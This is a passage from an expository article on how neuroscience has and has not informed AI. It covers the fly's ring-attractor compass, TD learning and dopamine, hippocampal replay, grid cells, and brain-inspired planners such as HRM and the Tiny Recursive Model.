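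Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows what the error would be. When the eye overshoots a target, an experimenter can measure by how much and look for that quantity in the climbing fibres. No one can yet do the same for a badly chosen word or a poor plan. Simulations can show only what the circuit might contribute. In *Cerebellar microcircuits enable robust evidence-based decisions through cortico–cerebellar coupling*, a model cerebellum helped a model cortex decide between left and right when the evidence for the two overlapped, because sparser granule-cell activity separated the signals. Marr and Albus proposed that granule cells separate signals in this way, but the simulation doesn't establish that real brains use them to make decisions.

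## Memory, reward and navigation

The fruit fly's heading circuit is the clearest case of a well-understood circuit that represents something internal. A ring of neurons in the fly's brain tracks which way it is facing. No sense organ measures heading directly, and the ring keeps representing it in the dark and while the fly stands still. Experimenters can still measure the fly's heading from outside and compare it with the neurons' activity, which is much harder to do for a plan or a thought.

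### The fly's compass

The fly's compass is in the central complex, a group of structures in the middle of the insect brain. One of these structures, the ellipsoid body, is shaped like a doughnut and divided into 16 wedges. Just under 50 compass neurons have branches there, and each neuron's branches fill one wedge. At any moment the neurons in a few neighbouring wedges are active and the rest are nearly silent. As the fly turns, this "bump" of activity moves round the doughnut, so its position indicates the fly's heading.

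Neurons that prefer similar headings excite one another, which keeps the bump going without outside input. Neurons that prefer very different headings inhibit one another, which stops it from spreading or splitting in two. Theorists call such a network a ring attractor. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, describe it with this equation:

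τ · dhⱼ/dt = −hⱼ + (1/N) Σₖ [J_I + J_E cos(θⱼ − θₖ) + v sin(θⱼ − θₖ)] · f(hₖ) + c

Here hⱼ is the activity of neuron j, θⱼ is the heading at which that neuron is most active, and N is the number of neurons. The function f passes on only positive activity, τ sets how fast the cells respond, and c is a constant input. J_E sets the strength of the local excitation, J_I is a negative number that sets the strength of the broad inhibition, and v is the turning speed.

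Six neurons are enough to show how it works. With J_E = 4, J_I = −1, c = 1 and no turning, each neuron excites itself with a weight of 3 and its two neighbours with a weight of 1. It inhibits the neurons 120 degrees away with a weight of 3 and the one opposite with a weight of 5. These two patterns of activity then stay as they are:

| Preferred heading | 0° | 60° | 120° | 180° | 240° | 300° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
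| Bump at 0° | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Bump at 30° | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the neuron at 0° receives (3·3 + 1·1.5 + 1·1.5)/6 + 1 = 3, which equals its current activity. The neuron at 180° receives (−5·3 − 3·1.5 − 3·1.5)/6 + 1 = −3, so it stays silent. If the fly turns with v = 1, the neuron at 60° gains 0.65 and the neuron at 300° loses 0.65, so the bump moves towards 60°.

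In the fly, a second set of cells does the pushing. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, worked out the steps:

1. The compass neurons send a copy of the bump to each half of another structure, the protocerebral bridge.
2. "Shift" neurons in each half combine this copy with a signal about turning. Those in the left half fire more during left turns, and those in the right half during right turns.
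3. The shift neurons send their output back to the doughnut, but to wedges slightly to one side of the bump. The left half's output lands on the clockwise side and the right half's on the other.
4. Whichever half is more active pulls the bump towards its own side.

The team recorded the turning signals in walking flies. On average, a shift neuron fired 5.6 more spikes per second during fast turns towards its preferred side than during fast turns away from it. Blocking the shift neurons' output showed that the compass neurons depend on it.

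Theorists proposed this mechanism long before anyone saw the wiring. In 1984 James Ranck reported cells in rats that fire when the head points in a particular direction, and by the mid-1990s theorists had explained them with ring attractors, including side rings that shift the bump. The fly's anatomy later confirmed that at least one animal uses something like this. The rat's wiring is still unmeasured, partly because its head-direction cells are spread over several regions of a far larger brain.

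*A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* adds detail to the theory by showing that the connections among the main cell types are consistent all the way round. Two extra types found only at the edges of the network may join its ends into a closed ring. The source of the broad inhibition is less certain, and *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits* (Chang, Huang and Lo, 2023) compares rival models of it. The wiring also raised a puzzle, because theorists had assumed that an accurate ring attractor needs very many neurons. With only a few, the bump should drift towards a few preferred headings and fail to follow slow turns, but Noorman and colleagues found several flies whose compass did not have either problem.

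Mathematical analysis has shown that a small ring of neurons can hold any heading if its excitation has exactly the right strength. A ring of N neurons has N − 3 such strengths, which for six neurons are 2.4, 4 and 12. At a strength of 3 or 6, the bump of activity that represents the heading drifts. A small ring is therefore sensitive to noise and slight tuning errors, and a wiring map doesn't show how a real fly keeps its synapses so well adjusted.

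Another part of the central complex uses the heading to steer. According to *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits*, some neurons represent the direction the fly wants to go in and alter the balance between pairs of steering cells that turn it left or right. Researchers can therefore study a simple goal and the behaviour that serves it in one small set of cells.

### Compasses for robots

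Several groups have built ring attractors for machines, mostly to represent the angle of a joint. In *Neuromorphic Spiking Ring Attractor for Proprioceptive Joint-State Estimation*, Ferrari, Davidhi and colleagues (2026) turned Noorman's equation into a network of 120 spiking neurons that tracks the neck angle of a simulated humanoid robot. A neck can't turn in a full circle, so they made part of the ring unable to hold a bump. This reduced the average error from 12.4 to 10.7 degrees when the neck used its full range. A 40-neuron version on a neuromorphic chip kept its bump steady for five seconds without input.

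*A Spiking Ring-Attractor Architecture for Representation and Control of Revolute Robot Joints* (Htet, Rodriguez Jimenez and colleagues, 2026) uses one ring for a joint's present angle and another for its target. The difference between them pushes the first ring's bump of activity towards the position of the second's and sets the joint's speed, much as a fly compares its heading with its goal. It moved all seven joints of a Tiago robot arm in the right direction, but some ended much closer to their targets than others. Ordinary joint sensors are accurate to a fraction of a degree, so the case for such networks depends on low power use, which neither group measured against a conventional controller.

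*RingNav* (Rajyaguru, Tajne and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that estimates a small drone's heading from its camera. The program represents the heading as a point on a circle, as the brain circuit does, but doesn't model the circuit's neurons. A network with 10,600 adjustable numbers estimates the turn between one image and the next, and the program stores the heading as two numbers, its cosine and sine, which it rotates by that turn. On a standard set of simulated flights, the average error per turn was 0.59 degrees, compared with 0.81 for a similar network that had to learn its own form of memory. Most of the improvement came from storing the heading on a circle. Simpler versions of the program had almost the same error whether they learned the rule for updating the heading (0.636 degrees) or had it built in (0.641 degrees).

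Larger programs that reconstruct the camera's whole movement were much more accurate on the same flights, with errors of about 0.2 degrees. RingNav's advantage is that it is small enough to run 27 times a second on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, a very small computer. It also suggests that an engineer needs little of the fly's circuit, because two lines of trigonometry can replace the ring once people know that the circuit adds up turns on a circle. The biology was still useful as a reminder to give the memory the shape of the thing it represents. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) applies the idea more loosely, with a learned heading module whose connections only start out arranged in a ring.

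### Learning from reward

The central difficulty of reinforcement learning is that a reward often arrives long after the action that earned it. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, deals with this by learning from changes in its own predictions. The learner estimates a value V for each situation, meaning the total reward it expects from then on. After each step it calculates an error:

δ = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

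Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to V(now). In an animal, inborn drives such as thirst determine what counts as a reward.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a drop of juice worth 1 follows a second later. To keep the numbers simple, let γ be 1 and let the learner correct half of each error. Nothing predicts the light, so the value just before it is 0.

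| Trial | Value of the light | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Juice withheld | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Wolfram Schultz found this pattern in monkeys. He recorded from dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrain while the animals learned that a signal predicted juice. At first the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. After training they responded to the signal instead of the juice. If Schultz withheld the juice, their firing dropped below its usual rate when the juice was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that dopamine neurons signal the TD error.

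Ordinary TD learning estimates only the average reward. In 2017 the AI researchers Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos refined it with programs that learn the whole range of possible rewards. One way to do this is to use many predictors that weigh good and bad surprises differently. If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10, a predictor that weighs both kinds of surprise equally settles at 5. One that learns three times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones settles at 7.5, and one with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. In 2020 Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice differ in much this way, with some weighing good surprises more heavily and others bad ones.

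The TD account of dopamine still has critics. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine release in mice better fits a rule in which the animal works back from a reward to its likely causes. Some dopamine neurons also respond to movement. Even so, few theories of any deep brain region have made such specific predictions and had so many confirmed.

### Whether the algorithm came from animals

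Gershman, who doubted that weight sharing came from the visual cortex, also doubts that experiments on animal conditioning were enough to inspire TD learning. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published a major paper on conditioning in 1981 and a chapter on the same subject in 1990. Both relied on largely the same experiments, but only the second used TD learning. If the experiments had been enough, he argues, Sutton and Barto should have had the algorithm by 1981. In his account, they developed it by working out what problem a reward-seeking machine has to solve, and only then found that it explained conditioning. The dopamine findings came later still. He thinks this supports his broader view that neuroscience is better at confirming engineers' ideas than at supplying them.

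Hassabis and colleagues instead trace the origin of reinforcement learning to research on animal learning. Their main example is second-order conditioning. An animal first learns that a light predicts food, then sees a tone followed by the light without any food, and comes to value the tone as well. TD learning explains this. When the light follows the tone, the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the tone gains value although no reward has followed it.

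Sutton and Barto's textbook gives some support to each side. It traces TD learning partly to psychologists' idea that a signal for food can itself act as a reward, and partly to a draughts-playing program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959. The program adjusted its assessment of a position using its assessment of later positions, a method Samuel doesn't appear to have taken from psychology. Animal research probably helped to define the problem and suggest what a solution should explain, but that research was about behaviour. Whichever account is right, nobody derived TD learning from a brain circuit, so it is a poor precedent for copying circuits.

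### Fast and slow memory

The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each side of the brain, is necessary for forming new memories of events. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems to explain why the brain keeps the hippocampus separate from the cortex. In their theory, the hippocampus stores a single experience immediately, while the cortex learns general knowledge slowly from many experiences.

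The reason for the split is a weakness of neural networks called catastrophic forgetting. McClelland and colleagues took a network that had learned facts about birds and fish and taught it that a penguin is a bird that swims. When they trained it on penguins alone, it learned the new facts quickly but began to make mistakes about other animals. When they mixed penguins in with the old examples, it learned more slowly but kept what it knew. The hippocampus could provide such a mixture by replaying stored experiences to the cortex. Recordings from rats fit this idea, since hippocampal cells that fire in sequence while a rat runs along a track later fire in the same order during sleep.

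DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen, used a similar method. It stored its last million steps of play and trained on random samples of 32 at a time. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so training on them in order would repeatedly push the network towards whatever was happening at that moment. In Breakout, DQN scored about 317 points with this "experience replay" and about 10 without it.

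Hassabis and colleagues credit experience replay directly to theories of hippocampal replay. Hassabis and his co-author Dharshan Kumaran both worked on DQN, so they were well placed to know what its designers had in mind. But Long-Ji Lin, then at Carnegie Mellon University, had introduced experience replay under that name by 1992, three years before the theory of complementary learning systems, mainly so that a robot could learn from fewer trials. Neuroscience may have encouraged DeepMind to use replay, but the method already existed in AI. Later programs replayed surprising or important steps more often, and Hassabis and colleagues compare this with evidence that the hippocampus preferentially replays events that led to large rewards.

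Their case for biological influence is stronger for another method, elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind published in 2017. Microscope studies of mice had shown that learning enlarges some synapses, that the enlarged ones persist for months while the animal learns other things, and that shrinking them again makes it forget. Elastic weight consolidation protects a network's important weights in a similar way. When the network learns task B after task A, it minimises

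L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where L_B is the error on task B, wᵢ* is the value that weight i had after task A, Fᵢ measures how much task A depends on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the protection. Each weight is in effect attached by a spring to its old value, and the springs are stiffest for the weights that matter most.

Both problems are now familiar to people who train language models. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues found that a language model could learn a large new body of text about as well as if they had retrained it from scratch, provided they managed its learning rate and mixed in some old text. Five percent old text was enough when the new text resembled the old, but switching from English to German required 25 percent. Mixing in old text is the same remedy as in the penguin example, at a much larger scale, and it needs no hippocampus because the developer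 keeps the old data.

Other methods limit which weights can change. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then retested it on old ones. Its score on the old questions fell by 89 percent after ordinary training and by 71 percent with LoRA. It fell by 11 percent when training could change only the memory slots that the model used unusually heavily for the new facts. The fly's smell circuit protects old memories on the same principle.

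Neuroscientists have proposed other functions for replay. *Flexible modulation of sequence generation in the entorhinal–hippocampal system* (McNamee, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2021) argues that exploring, consolidating memories and planning each need a different kind of replayed sequence, and proposes how one circuit could switch between them. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* suggests that the prefrontal cortex could learn the layout of an environment from replay during sleep or rest, then use it to plan.

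### Grid cells in trained networks

The hippocampus also contains place cells, each of which fires when an animal is in a particular spot. Next to it is the entorhinal cortex, where in 2005 the laboratory of May-Britt and Edvard Moser described grid cells. A grid cell fires at many spots, which form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. Adding three sets of stripes, turned 60 degrees from one another, gives a good approximation of its activity at position x:

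g(x) = cos(k₁·x) + cos(k₂·x) + cos(k₃·x)

The vectors k₁, k₂ and k₃ have the same length and set the directions and spacing of the stripes.

In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to work out its position from its speed and turns alone, as a rat can in the dark. They trained it to match the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. About a quarter of the 512 units in one layer developed grid-like patterns of activity. An artificial agent that used this network found its way through virtual mazes and took new shortcuts when they opened. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei independently reported grid-like units the same year. It seemed that any network that learns to navigate might develop the brain's solution.

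Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained thousands of networks with different settings. Most learned to keep track of position, but few developed grid-like units. Whether grids appeared depended mainly on the shape the modellers gave the simulated place cells in the training target. Grids appeared when each place cell had an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround of suitable widths, and those widths also determined the grid's spacing. The team argued that real place cells don't have this form, and that the modellers had therefore built in the result.

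The mathematics shows why the shape matters. A single bell curve contains broad patterns most strongly, so it favours no particular spacing. Subtracting a wider bell curve, as in the formula for the retina's receptive fields, removes the broadest patterns and leaves one spacing stronger than the rest. If the curves have equal total weight and widths σ₁ and σ₂, the strongest stripes satisfy

k² = 4 · ln(σ₂/σ₁) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)

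where k is the length of the stripe vectors. With widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, the stripes repeat about every 78 centimetres. Doubling both widths doubles that distance, so anyone who sets the widths has also set the scale of the grid.

Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied later in 2022, in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They said that a theory of this kind, which they had published in 2019, correctly predicted which of Schaeffer's networks would form grids. They argued that failures under settings the theory rules out are not evidence against it. Schaeffer's team answered in 2023 that this conceded the main point, because the outcome still depended on assumptions about place cells that biology doesn't support.

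The two sides largely agree about what the networks do but disagree about whether real place cells resemble the training targets. Until that is settled, the networks show that grids are one good solution under certain conditions, but not that learning to navigate is enough to produce them. Schaeffer and colleagues have since trained networks to meet mathematical requirements for a good code, and obtained units with grid-like patterns of several sizes without using place cells as targets. This is better evidence that grids are useful, although the researchers again chose the requirements knowing what they hoped to find.

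Grid cells matter for cognition because their code might also organise abstract ideas. In a 2016 brain-imaging study, people sorted objects that varied along two dimensions, and the scans showed a grid-like signal, as if the people were moving through a space of concepts. Hassabis and colleagues call the finding interesting but say it needs much more support.

### The hippocampus and the transformer

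The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, which James Whittington and colleagues published in 2020, is a model of how the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex learn the structure of an environment. One part tracks position by updating a code with each movement, and the other stores what the animal saw at each position. After training on many environments with the same layout, the model can predict what lies at the end of a path it has never taken, and some of its units resemble grid cells and place cells.

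In 2022 Whittington, Joseph Warren and Timothy Behrens showed that this memory is mathematically close to the attention step in a transformer. Suppose the memory has stored observations v₁, v₂ and so on, each at a position with code k₁, k₂ and so on. If synapses grow stronger when cells on both sides are active, a query q retrieves

Σᵢ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ

so each observation counts in proportion to how well its position matches the query. A transformer retrieves

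Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

and d is the length of the codes. The exponential makes the best match count for more. If two memories match with scores of 4 and 2 after scaling, the first formula gives them two-thirds and one-third of the weight, and the second gives them 88 and 12 percent. The team also replaced the transformer's usual labels for word order with position codes that update with each movement, and grid-like and place-like units appeared.

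This is a more precise link between transformers and the brain than the comparisons with visual attention, but it came five years after the transformer, whose inventors were working on machine translation. It also links transformers only to a model of the hippocampus, and that model may be wrong. *Latent representations in hippocampal network model co-evolve with behavioral exploration* objects that the learning rules in such models generally need information from elsewhere in the network, which a synapse is unlikely to have. However, according to *A Biologically Interpretable Cognitive Architecture for Online Structuring of Episodic Memories* (2025), models that rely only on simple local learning, which is more realistic, can't generalise as well as standard artificial networks.

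Reinforcement learning has also supplied a theory of place cells. In 1993 Dayan proposed that a learner could store, for each situation s, a discounted count M(s, s′) of how often it expects to visit every other situation s′. The value of s is then the sum of M(s, s′) · r(s′), so if a reward moves, the learner can recalculate values at once without relearning M. In 2017 Kimberly Stachenfeld, Matthew Botvinick and Gershman proposed that place cells represent these expected visits. *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (Yamazaki, 2026) extends the idea with signals about objects and motivation, and its model reproduces how place cells cluster around rewards and objects.

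### A planner built on a cognitive map

Wolfgang Maass's group at Graz University of Technology has tried to take ideas about the hippocampus in the other direction, from neuroscience into a planning program. A cognitive map is an internal representation of how places or situations relate to one another. In Stöckl, Yang and Maass (2024), *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan*, the network learns such a map by predicting what it will observe after each action, using only changes that are local to each synapse. It represents every situation as a list of numbers, s, and every action as another list, a, such that

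s(next) ≈ s(now) + a

To plan, the network subtracts its current situation from the goal and picks the available action that points most nearly in that direction. Suppose it is at (0, 0) and the goal is at (3, 1). A step east, (1, 0), scores 3·1 + 1·0 = 3, a step north scores 1, and a step west scores −3, so it goes east. If a wall blocks the way east, it goes north and then repeats the calculation. Real maps use many more dimensions, so that situations connected by short paths can lie close together even if the problem isn't spatial.

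*Robot Arm Control via Cognitive Map Learners* (2026) reports that the method finds routes competitive with those of Dijkstra's algorithm and A*, two standard algorithms for finding shortest paths. Unlike them, it can't guarantee the shortest route. Stöckl and colleagues also used the method for mazes and for controlling legged bodies.

In July 2026, Graz University of Technology (2026) announced a successor developed with researchers in China and Italy. It combines the map with two further ideas from studies of the hippocampus. One is random sampling, in which the system simulates possible next steps and follows those that lead towards the goal. The other is compositional coding, which builds plans from reusable parts. The group tested the system on navigating a two-dimensional space and an abstract space with more dimensions, and on assembling and taking apart a silhouette made of building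 blocks. According to Yukun Yang, one of its developers, the system can adapt to a changed situation without retraining.

These tests involve real planning, but on small problems with clearly defined situations and actions. The developers say the work is at an early stage and isn't meant to rival large language models. They expect it to suit robots and other low-power devices. The university says it uses far less energy than large networks, though its announcement contains no measurements. The system copies a computation that researchers think the hippocampus may perform, but uses nothing from the hippocampus's measured wiring. Even if it plans well, that would not show that the hippocampus performs this computation.

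## Prefrontal cortex, and why knowledge thins out away from the senses

The prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead, is the region people most often associate with planning and reasoning. Damage to it can leave sight, speech and general knowledge largely intact. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal damage who did well on intelligence tests but broke the rules and left tasks unfinished when given a set of shopping errands. Neuroscientists have several solid findings about this region, but no description that an engineer could use to build a planner.

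### What prefrontal neurons do

Some prefrontal neurons keep firing while an animal remembers something. In experiments published in 1989, Shintaro Funahashi, Charles Bruce and Patricia Goldman-Rakic flashed a spot at one of eight positions while a monkey stared at the centre of a screen. After a few seconds' delay, the monkey had to look where the spot had been. Some neurons fired throughout the delay, each for its own preferred position. Theorists explain this with a ring attractor, like the fly's compass. If they are right, a bump of activity that drifts during the delay should pull the monkey's gaze off target in the same direction. Klaus Wimmer and colleagues confirmed this prediction in 2014.

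Later recordings from Earl Miller's laboratory at MIT suggest that the steady firing comes partly from averaging over many trials. On a single trial, neurons often fire in short bursts, and temporary changes in synapses may hold the memory between bursts. This debate matters little to engineers, since any computer can store a position. Deciding what to store and when to replace it is harder.

The leading account gives that job to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum. Their output normally holds back the thalamus, a relay that excites the cortex. When cells in the striatum suppress that output, the brake comes off and the prefrontal cortex takes in something new. The simplest version of such a gate is

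m(new) = g · x + (1 − g) · m(old)

where m is the stored content, x is the present input, and g is 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is shut. Dopamine's reward errors train the gate.

Suppose a person watches a stream of characters. After a 1, they must press a button whenever an X follows an A, and after a 2, whenever a Y follows a B. They need one memory gate that opens for digits and stays shut for letters, and another that opens for every letter. In 2006 Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank published a model of the basal ganglia and prefrontal cortex that learned this task. But Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had already put gates into an artificial network called long short-term memory in 1997, to stop error signals from fading during training.

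Prefrontal neurons also respond to mixtures of task features, such as a particular picture under a particular rule. A task might require the response "left" for matching pictures under rule 1 and for non-matching pictures under rule 2. A neuron that adds up separate signals for "match" and "rule 1" can't solve this, for the same reason that the cerebellum needs combination cells. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported in 2013 that many neurons in the monkey's prefrontal cortex respond to combinations, and that these responses weakened on trials when the monkey made a mistake.

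Not every mixture is useful in this way. Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, found that neurons in the mouse's medial prefrontal cortex add together the expected reward and the animal's choice, and a sum alone doesn't solve the matching task. Even non-additive mixing only describes the form of a code, not its purpose, because a network with random connections would also produce it.

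These findings fall well short of a template. Nobody can control, or even list, the inputs to a patch of prefrontal cortex. Researchers have not agreed on what it does, and no model predicts its responses across a wide range of new situations the way models of V1 predict responses to new pictures. Theorists therefore have to assume much of what goes into their models. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, for example, represents the prefrontal cortex as a trained network that exchanges signals with a module representing regions such as the hippocampus and basal ganglia. That module has a fixed set of computations, and the paper leaves open how a brain would acquire them.

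### A planner with prefrontal-style modules

Engineers have nevertheless built systems in the prefrontal cortex's name. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, divided planning among six copies of a language model, each with its own instructions and a few examples. They compare most of the copies to parts of the prefrontal cortex:

| Module | Job | Brain area |
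|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | Sets intermediate goals | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
| Actor | Proposes moves | None named |
| Monitor | Rejects moves that break the rules | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | Works out the situation after a move | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many moves remain | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Orchestrator | Decides whether a goal has been reached | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

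The system, called the Modular Agentic Planner, improved on GPT-4, the 2023 model it was built from. It solved nearly seven times as many three-disk Tower of Hanoi problems as GPT-4 alone. On a block-stacking test with misleading names, it solved 27.4 percent of problems, compared with 10.6 percent for GPT-4 given worked examples of step-by-step reasoning.

The Monitor contributed most. When Mondal and colleagues removed it, 31 percent of proposed moves in the Tower of Hanoi broke the rules, compared with none when they removed any other module. But they say they needed the Monitor because language models tend to invent moves or ignore constraints. The Monitor also checks whether a move is legal under the rules, whereas the leading theory of the anterior cingulate holds that it detects when incompatible responses are active together. In that theory, conflict is roughly the product of the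 two responses' activities, so 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The planner also beat a group of GPT-4 copies that all had the same role, so specialised roles helped. But nobody compared the brain's supposed division of labour with a different division into six roles. The 2025 journal version, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, concludes that the results show the benefit of using knowledge from cognitive neuroscience. The experiments support only the earlier version's conclusion, that a modular approach helps.

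### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A better-known case has had much harder tests. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, took three ideas from the brain: higher areas integrate information over longer periods than lower ones, different levels run at different speeds, and feedback loops refine a result repeatedly. Their network, HRM, has a fast "low-level" module and a slow "high-level" one, both small transformers. The low-level module updates its state z_L several times, using the puzzle x and the high-level state z_H, before the high-level module updates once:

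z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), repeated T times

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once

After a few such cycles, the network reads an answer from z_H. It then starts another pass from the states it has reached, for up to 16 passes in all. During training, it receives a correction after every pass.

HRM has only 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 examples per type of puzzle. It solved 55 percent of the very hard Sudokus and 74.5 percent of the large mazes in its test sets. The language models that Wang and colleagues tested scored zero on both. In ARC-AGI puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

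Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the mouse's cortex, using the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a network's activity varies in:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance in direction i. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.7. In HRM the ratio was 90 for the high-level module and 30 for the low-level one, a factor of 3.0. The corresponding factor between high and low areas in the mouse is about 2.25. An untrained HRM showed no such difference.

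Wang and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and a simpler explanation is possible. If z_H holds the current answer, it has to vary in many ways across 100 different Sudokus, whether or not the network is organised like a cortex.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, tested which parts of HRM mattered. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32 percent on hidden tasks from the first version of the benchmark and 2 percent on those from the harder second version. When the testers replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's, even though nobody had tuned the replacement. HRM also uses more computation, which may account for some of the gap.

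The outer loop mattered far more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of that benefit came from the extra passes during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one at test time still scored more than 15 points higher than a network trained with one.

HRM's reasoning is also narrow. It receives a label for each puzzle rather than the puzzle's example pairs side by side, and it learns during training which transformation goes with which label, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose label is new. When the testers trained it only on the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles, leaving out 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31 percent, compared with 41 percent before. ARC Prize concludes that most of HRM's performance comes from learning the particular puzzles it is evaluated on.

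### Taking the biology out

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, dropped HRM's biological justification altogether. In her account, z_H is simply the current answer and z_L is scratch work. Her Tiny Recursive Model uses one two-layer network for both jobs and has a quarter of HRM's parameters or fewer on these tests:

| Puzzle set | HRM, percent solved | Tiny Recursive Model, percent solved |
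|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55.0 | 87.4 |
| Maze-Hard | 74.5 | 85.3 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3 | 44.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0 | 7.8 |

The Sudoku score comes from a version without attention, which solved none of the mazes. The version with attention scored 74.7 percent on Sudoku, still well above HRM's score.

Her ablations on Sudoku are directly relevant to the biology. Using two separate networks, as HRM does, lowered the score from 87.4 to 82.4 percent. Splitting the scratch work into several states lowered it to 77.6. The largest fall, to 56.5, came from restoring HRM's training shortcut, which sends errors back through only the last step of each module. Wang and colleagues had defended that shortcut partly as more biologically plausible than sending errors back through the whole sequence.

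Like HRM, the Tiny Recursive Model depends on puzzle labels. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy fell to zero when the puzzle's label was blank or random. The model also reached most of its final accuracy at the first recursion step, which fits ARC Prize's finding that loops matter mainly in training.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, compared HRM with several other networks on Sudoku. Networks that repeatedly refined their answer beat those that didn't, but a plain transformer run in a loop solved slightly more puzzles than HRM. They also tested whether HRM's modules have fixed roles as planner and worker. The high-level state mainly held the evolving solution in Sudoku, but in mazes the low-level state held the path for most of the calculation. Replacing the low-level state with one from another maze lowered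 the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step.

HRM's results in these tests came mainly from its feedback loops, one of the three principles it borrowed from the brain. The parts that were specific to the brain, two levels running at different speeds, added little or nothing. But as ARC Prize points out, the Universal Transformer had already combined a loop with a learned rule for stopping. The loop was also the idea that spread, and ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop".

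### A circuit model that learned as animals did

A third project stays much closer to the biology. Technology Networks' *Computational Model of the Brain Matches Animals in Learning* describes a model published in 2025 by researchers at Dartmouth College, MIT and Stony Brook University. The researchers built it from small circuits of a few neurons each. In one circuit, excitatory cells compete through shared inhibitory cells until only one remains active. Larger structures represent the cortex, the striatum, the brainstem and a group of cells that release acetylcholine in bursts.

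The model had to sort patterns of dots into two categories, a task that Earl Miller's laboratory had given to animals. At first, the acetylcholine bursts made it try different responses. As it learned, stronger connections from the cortex and striatum suppressed the bursts, and its choices became more consistent. It learned at nearly the same uneven pace as the animals, although nobody had fitted it to their data. As in the animals, the rhythms of its cortex and striatum became more synchronised with each other during learning.

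The strongest evidence for the model is an unexpected match with animal recordings. About 20 percent of the model's neurons were active mainly before errors. Richard Granger of Dartmouth, the senior researcher, said the team first took this for a quirk of the model, then found similar neurons in the recordings, where nobody had noticed them. Miller suggests such cells might help an animal try alternatives in case the rules change.

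This is a good test of a theory of the brain, but it offers little to AI so far. The task is simple, and its answer depends on a picture in front of the animal. Matching learning curves also don't show which of the many biological details mattered. Finding out would require testing versions that leave out one detail at a time. The team's main aim is to test drugs on simulated brains, and some of its members have founded a company to do so.

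### Why knowledge is uneven

The retina is easier to understand than the prefrontal cortex for several separate reasons. They often occur together, so they are easy to mistake for a single reason.

An experimenter can choose the picture that V1 processes, but can only set the task for the prefrontal cortex, whose input also includes what the animal remembers, expects and wants. Two trials that look identical to the experimenter may therefore give the prefrontal cortex quite different inputs.

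Cells near the senses are easier to predict because few nonlinear steps separate them from the stimulus. If a cell only adds up weighted light from an 8 by 8 patch, its responses to 64 single spots predict its response to any picture. Simple ganglion cells in the retina come close to this. If a cell also responds to particular combinations of spots, there are 2,016 pairs and 41,664 groups of three to test. Each further stage of processing can add more such interactions.

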